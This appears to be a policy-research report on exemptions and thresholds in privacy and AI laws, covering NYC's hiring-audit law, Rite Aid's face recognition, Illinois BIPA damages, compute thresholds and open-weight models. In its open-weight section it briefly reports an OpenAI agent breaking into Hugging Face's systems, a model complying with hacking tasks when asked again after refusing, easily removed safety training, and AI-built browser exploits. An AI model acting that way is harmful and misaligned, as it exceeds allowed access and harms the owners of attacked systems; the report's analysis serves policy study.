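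Few employers have published audits. Fleischer-Black found audit results from five companies in the law's first months, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports nineteen audits in the first six months. In the most systematic check, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers on behalf of would-be applicants. They found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) a notice.

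An employer that posts nothing might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, so the study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios of 0.8 or better, possibly because employers with worse results didn't post them.

Poor enforcement made the effect of the definition even harder to see. The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Operators misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about the law. The city found one problem among 32 companies it reviewed, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same group, according to the blog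 post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which usually argues for lighter regulation, said the audit found "significant enforcement gaps".

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. But better telephone routing won't help an applicant whose employer has concluded that the law doesn't apply. To find out how many such employers there are, the city would have to ask companies that posted nothing what software they use and how they weigh its scores. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, which might supply part of the answer.

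### Face recognition in Rite Aid stores

The harm from security exemptions is easier to see in the case of Rite Aid, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated it. The pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier theft. In December 2023 the FTC accused the company of failing to prevent foreseeable harm to customers.

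Rite Aid had built a database of tens of thousands of people, often from blurry security camera or phone images. When the software matched a shopper to one of them, it alerted staff, who followed people around the store, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. The FTC counted thousands of false matches. Over five days, the software matched shoppers in more than 130 stores, from New York to California, to the same person. In another incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

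The FTC said Rite Aid's face recognition system was more likely to produce false matches in neighbourhoods where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid had also put the system disproportionately in these neighbourhoods. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas.

Rite Aid used its face recognition system in Seattle, among other cities, but shoppers there couldn't rely on Washington's biometric law because it exempts efforts to prevent shoplifting. Texas's 2026 exemption for AI security tools would probably cover a similar system today. The FTC used its general power to stop unfair business practices, more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and made it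 delete the images, but customers got no money.

The case doesn't show that security exemptions are always a mistake. BIPA's requirement of a signed release effectively bans this kind of surveillance, because thieves won't sign, and stores lose money to theft. But the FTC said Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked how often it was wrong. A purpose exemption could require both testing and tracking, which would cost a shop far less than losing the technology. In 2024, Colorado's legislators took the blunter approach of leaving facial recognition out of their exemption for fraud prevention.

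### Liability for every scan

Employers without an exemption also paid for BIPA's strictness, and some faced very large potential damages. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, scanned her finger to use a company computer. In 2023, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that each scan created a new claim. According to Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*, White Castle warned that a class of up to 9,500 workers could then claim more than $17 billion, which is about $1.8 million per worker.

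| Case | Largest figure | How it arises | What the company paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's photo software | About $30 billion | $5,000 for each of six million users | $650 million |
| White Castle's computers | Over $17 billion | A violation at every scan by up to 9,500 workers | About $9.4 million |
| BNSF Railway's gates | $228 million jury verdict | $5,000 for each of 45,600 truck drivers | $75 million |

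White Castle's settlement came to roughly $1,000 per worker, the damages for one negligent violation. The two sides apparently settled as if the court had counted one violation per worker instead of one per scan. The potential $17 billion in damages still mattered, because a company facing even a small chance of bankruptcy may pay to settle a weak claim.

Critics also doubt that fingerprint clocks do much harm. Capitol Fax reported in 2023 that Littler, a law firm that represents employers, argued that the clocks store only an encrypted string of numbers and that it is "virtually impossible" to reconstruct the fingerprint from it. This is a fair point about stolen fingerprints, but the same string might also identify a worker in another system that uses the same software.

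Litigation costs are harder to total than either side suggests. Meisel counted more than 2,000 BIPA suits since about 2018. The Institute for Legal Reform (2026), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, criticises court rulings on BIPA in a paper that puts Illinois's tort costs at $21.3 billion in 2022. That sum includes every kind of injury claim in the state, such as car accidents and medical errors, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of biometric privacy suits.

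### The 2024 amendment and *Clay*

In *Cothron*, the court suggested that legislators clarify how to calculate damages. In 2023, Senate Democrats offered a deal that would have based damages on the number of workers instead of the number of scans, but raised the minimum award from $1,000 to $1,500. Capitol Fax reported that the state's retail, manufacturing and general business associations denounced the deal at a press conference. The sponsors withdrew it, and Senate President Don Harmon said the groups had "punched us in the nose".

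The groups did better by waiting for the 2024 amendment, which allows each person "at most, one recovery" when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. A second clause sets the same limit on recoveries for repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment left the award at $1,000 and did not mention cases already in court.

On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, applied it to those cases anyway in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its facilities. At $5,000 a scan, he alone could have claimed $7.5 million.

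Under Illinois law, when legislators don't specify an amendment's reach, judges apply it to pending cases if it changes procedure but not if it changes people's rights. Clay's side argued that turning 1,500 violations into one plainly changed his rights. The court disagreed for these reasons:

- The amendment altered only the section on damages and left the consent rules alone.
- *Cothron* had decided when a claim arises, for the purpose of filing deadlines, and not how much a person could recover.
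- Judges already had discretion over damages, so Clay had never been guaranteed $7.5 million.
- Illinois courts have long treated changes to remedies as procedural.

The ruling cut Clay's maximum to $5,000, plus legal fees. It doesn't bind Illinois state courts, but lawyers told Law360 they expected it to lower settlements (*Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026*, 2026). People still file BIPA suits often, and large groups of claimants can still recover large sums (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

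The amendment also reduced what an exemption is worth. In October 2026 Union Pacific failed to use BIPA's exemption for government contractors against a suit by potentially thousands of truck drivers (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*). If there were 5,000 drivers with 1,500 scans each, the exemption could have saved the railroad $7.5 billion to $37.5 billion on paper before the amendment, but only $5 million to $25 million after it.

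A legislature under pressure to exempt an industry could therefore lower the damages instead. Every company would still need consent, but none would face ruinous damages over a time clock. Damages set too low might not deter anyone, but at $1,000 per worker, an employer with 200 workers would owe $200,000, which is probably still more than a consent form costs.

### Products withheld and duties repeated

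Some companies respond to a strict law by withholding products or features from the state. Google kept its app for matching selfies with museum portraits out of Illinois, and Sony has done the same with its robot dog Aibo, which recognises its owners' faces. Amazon left out Illinois and Texas when it launched face recognition for Ring doorbells in December 2025. The risk of class actions can't fully explain these decisions, because Texans can't bring their own suits under the state's biometric law.

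Users lose out when companies withhold these features, but companies can sometimes avoid this by getting consent. In 2022 Meta turned off some face filters in Texas and Illinois, then said it would bring them back for users who opted in. Consent is harder to get for a doorbell that scans faces, because visitors and delivery drivers have no easy way to sign a release. Withholding the feature also protects those visitors, which offsets some of the owner's loss.

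GLBA imposes duties similar to those in state laws for privacy notices and security checks, but not for access, deletion, portability or correction (see the table of state rights above), so it only partly supports the usual defence of the bank exemption, that banks already have similar duties.

Compliance can still be expensive where a law doesn't overlap with existing rules. A 2019 impact assessment for California's attorney general estimated that companies would spend up to $55 billion on initially complying with the state's privacy law. It assumed about $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. On those figures, a firm of ten people would pay $5,000 per employee and a firm of 10,000 would pay $200. This difference supports exempting small firms, although the assessment forecast the costs before the law took effect.

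### Staying small to avoid the rules

A threshold can itself do economic harm if companies hold back to stay below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour rules, including duties to set up a works council and share profits, begin at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

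The three economists compared the actual sizes of firms with a model of what they would be without the rules. They estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3% tax on labour. Productive firms that should have grown stayed small, and workers had fewer good employers to choose from. The total cost was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

Later work by Askenazy and colleagues (2022) suggests that part of the gap at 50 employees came from firms under-reporting their staff. In payroll records, which are harder to falsify, fewer firms cluster just below the threshold. If firms did under-report, the French economy lost less output than the 2016 estimate implies, but more workers went without protections the law gave them. Employers in New York City can similarly decide that a rule doesn't apply to them.

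The French result probably doesn't transfer well to thresholds in AI law. Thousands of French firms had about 50 workers, while only a few companies train models near 10²⁶ FLOP. A safety plan also costs little compared with a training run, and few companies would turn away customers to keep revenue under $500 million. But compute is easier to adjust than staff or revenue, so a developer might stop training just short of a limit. Models that fall below compute thresholds for reasons other than deliberate avoidance may matter more.

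The small-employer exemption in Colorado's 2024 act used the same 50-employee threshold as the French rules, but the act never took effect, so nobody can check whether Colorado firms would have stopped hiring at 49.

### Costs nobody has measured

No published study puts a money value on the protection people have lost through any of these exemptions. Much of the missing evidence would not be hard to collect if a legislature required it.

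| Unmeasured cost | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Harm to bank customers in states that exempt whole institutions | Data sales and fraud among nonbank lenders before and after Connecticut and Montana narrowed their exemptions |
| Applicants scored by software that employers consider outside New York City's law | A survey of employers' software and how they weigh its scores |
| False accusations from face recognition in states that exempt security uses | Reports from shops on alerts and errors |
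| What banks save by avoiding state privacy duties | A comparison of one bank's costs in California and Virginia |
| The value to Illinois residents of products that companies withhold | Sales of the same products in neighbouring states |
| Violations that BIPA's damages deterred | A count of employers that use consent forms in Illinois and in similar states |

The lack of data on harm favours exemptions. A company can tell a committee that a bill will cost it $2 million, and a trade association can add up its members' estimates. The people who would lose protection can't produce a matching figure because nobody keeps records of the harm, and an exemption removes the reporting duties that might have created them. Rite Aid's false facial recognition matches came to light only because the FTC could demand the company's files.

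## Model data: what compute thresholds and open-weight exclusions leave out

A bank exempt from BIPA has no reason to publish how many voices it records. AI developers are secretive too, but outsiders can estimate how much computing went into a model and test what it can do. They can therefore check the assumption that models below a compute threshold are less dangerous.

### How to estimate training compute

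*Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its public database of AI models, describes three ways to estimate training compute. The most direct multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is typically 30–50% in large runs because of delays in memory and in the network between chips.

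Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and reaches 35% of that. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than five times the EU's threshold and about half of California's and New York's. The 35% utilisation rate is a guess, but the total would still fall between those thresholds at 30% (4.7 × 10²⁵) or 50% (7.8 × 10²⁵). To cross the states' threshold at 35%, the developer would need either about 37,000 chips for the same 90 days or the same number of chips for 165 days.

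If a developer publishes a model's design, outsiders can count operations instead. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and only those count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 49 billion active parameters for the larger of its V4 models, V4-Pro, and more than 32 trillion tokens of initial training, or pretraining. Six times 49 billion times 32 trillion is 9.4 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

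V4-Pro would have crossed the EU's compute threshold with two trillion more training tokens, and the figure of "more than 32 trillion" doesn't rule that out. The EU also counts later training, which the calculation omits. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model is above the threshold.

Epoch AI estimates the compute of models with no published details by comparing their test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method assumes that capability rises with compute, so its results can't be used to test that assumption.

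### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI found 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. It had numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch labels the Claude figure speculative. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the counts are now too low.

Secrecy further lowers public counts of models above compute thresholds. Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, yet in September 2026 its largest known run was still Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other companies have very probably passed that without disclosing it. Epoch AI has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from the spring of 2026. The developers know whether they crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, but the public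 has to trust their calculations, much as job applicants in New York City have to trust an employer's view of its own software. In the EU, the European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to its *Article 52* page.

Forecasts suggest that both thresholds will soon cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central forecast of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It counts a later version of a model separately only if it involves a new training run of that size. For the EU's threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates these models had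 36 staff in July 2026. If staffing stayed the same, the top of GovAI's range would mean eight or nine models per person.

### Capable models below the lines

The table uses compute estimates and scores from Epoch AI. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
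|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | Undisclosed | 158 |

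Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. It is below the EU's compute threshold, while Grok 4 is above every threshold. GPT-5 scored higher than both and appears to be below the threshold in state law, although Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that rival labs had made.

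The comparison probably favors Kimi a little, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models harder for public tests, so their scores overstate how well the models do on unseen tests. But even after a large correction, Kimi, which is below the EU's compute threshold, would be far ahead of GPT-4, which is above it.

### Why capability and training compute separate

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, outscored it with less than a sixth of the training compute. That is nearly a threefold saving each year, or more, since V3 also scored higher. If that pace has held, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 would match one that took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ as their threshold. Part of the saving may have come from the training data, because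 stronger models may have written some of V3's training text.

**Distillation.** In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and other researchers further trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold. The new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics but did worse on graduate-level science questions. Neither California nor, apparently, the EU counts the compute used to train the teacher model toward the student model's total. New York's drafters had seen this gap, since their first text would have counted some distilled models.

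After pretraining, a developer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 this way, and the score rose nine points for about a fifth more compute. Part of the gain comes from extra computing at the time of use, because R1 reasons at length before it answers. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but a small addition to the total can produce a large gain in ability. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

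OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, which expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the later stage of training. Compute for the final run also excludes experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025, so the company's total R&D compute probably grew while the amount that a threshold measures fell.

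**More computing at the time of use.** Muennighoff's team also had its finished model reason for longer, which raised its score on one mathematics contest from 50% to 57% without further training. Making many attempts at a problem or using a long chain of steps can also improve results. By the operation-counting method, V4-Pro needs about 10¹¹ operations to process a token, so a cyberattack that used 100 million tokens would take about 10¹⁹. A million such attacks would take as much computing as the model's training, but they would not change whether the model was above or below a threshold.

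*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none attaches a duty to the computing done when a model is used. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including that computing in any measure of a model's performance. This would be hard to turn into a legal threshold because developers can't know in advance how much computing their users will use, and they never find out if the weights are open.

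### Open-weight models: lag, safeguards and benefits

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months:

| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
| Simulated company networks, July 2026 (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
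| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The AISI rows come from the UK's AI Security Institute, including its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put open-weight models' lag in 2025 at 6 to 10 months. The LessWrong forum analysis *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones, so the shorter figures may understate the lag. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

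A lag of months still gives defenders time to prepare, but the open-weight models that follow have the same abilities with fewer safeguards. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. These measures don't work on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own hardware. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after release, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when they asked again.

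Models have already demonstrated these abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It used security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. An attacker needs only one fix to be installed late.

Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, and nobody can change or withdraw a model that a business relies on. Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open model V4-Pro. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier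 on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than hospitals do.

An open-weight exclusion protects these benefits only to the extent that the law's duties would otherwise reduce them, which depends on the duty. The EU exempts developers of open models below its threshold from writing technical documentation, but DeepSeek already publishes its models' design in detail, so the exemption probably makes little difference to DeepSeek or the public. No open-weight developer, however, could meet a duty to be able to shut down every copy of its model. An exclusion from that duty would protect nearly all the benefits listed above, but it would also leave the Firefox attacks outside the law.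 No one has estimated how many open models would disappear under each kind of duty.

### Defences, updates and alternatives

The strongest critic in this literature is probably the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept her facts but disagree about the alternative. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo told Governor Newsom's expert group that a compute threshold is "an excellent initial filter", to be followed by tests of what a model can do. They wrote that any threshold is a bit arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66, but that compute is clear and hard to fake, and most developers will know which side of the threshold they are on. They also wrote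 that when two models run with the same amount of compute, the one trained with more still tends to do better.

This is a good argument for closed models, where a regulator needs some legal trigger before it can demand access, but a weaker one for open models. A filter is safe if the models it lets through don't need testing, and the EU's would let through Kimi K2.5 and perhaps V4-Pro. A regulator can also download an open model and test it without any trigger, as AISI did. Running the tests is cheap, with one attempt at AISI's simulated network costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But experts need a long time to build such a network, and AISI's results cover only hacking, so regulators would still lack a cheap test for dangerous biology.

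Arnold and Bernardo thought that updating is perhaps the most important part of an AI law. They suggested that a named, competent body review the law regularly, and that a clause state the law's purpose so that its scope doesn't drift. They also wanted any open-source exemption to be revisable, with a higher burden of proof for ending it.

Deciding whether to raise or lower a compute threshold is hard. Better algorithms make models below a fixed threshold more capable every year, which is a reason to lower it, but growing budgets also push more models over it, which is a reason to raise it. In the EU, the pressure has mostly been to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua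 Bengio backed a revision that would let companies rebut the presumption. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would put 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's 2025 list below it, including both from the French company Mistral.

According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria would let it designate a capable model below the threshold. By April it had not committed to a new threshold, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

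Proposals for international agreements also disagree on compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which name a threshold above which they would ban training. These thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. One proposal also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on training after the first stage, which would address gains like R1's more directly than a single limit on total compute would.

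Another option is to regulate companies instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025, with a trigger based on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. This would cover the experiments that a compute count leaves out, and a company couldn't escape by splitting its work among several smaller models. But it would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply. Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds for now, and wrote that the special challenges come from the models and not from their creators. A law could cover large spenders whatever they trained, and any other developer once its model did well enough on a test of dangerous abilities. That would be more complicated, and it would leave those other developers with the same uncertainty as the Senate's draft bill.

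### Who bears the cost

A bank exemption mainly harms people who deal with the bank, such as a caller whose voice it records. They lose a specific right, usually a small one, and some could take their business elsewhere. Leaving a model outside a safety law largely puts at risk people who never chose to use it. Someone whose browser is attacked with the help of GLM-5.3, for example, may live in a country that had no say in the threshold. Most people will never be harmed, but a single incident could do a great deal of damage.

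A bank keeps most of what its exemption saves, while much of the benefit of open weights goes to people who download the models for free or pay a fraction of the usual price. So Olson's pattern of concentrated gains and scattered costs fits the open-weight exclusion less well than the bank exemption. It fits better when France and Germany ask for a higher threshold to help a few of their own companies.

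Removing the open-weight exclusion would close only part of the gap. Illinois could end its bank exemption and its courts could enforce the change, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which California would struggle to fine. A lower compute threshold would reach American and European developers first, and people could still download Chinese models such as Kimi or GLM.
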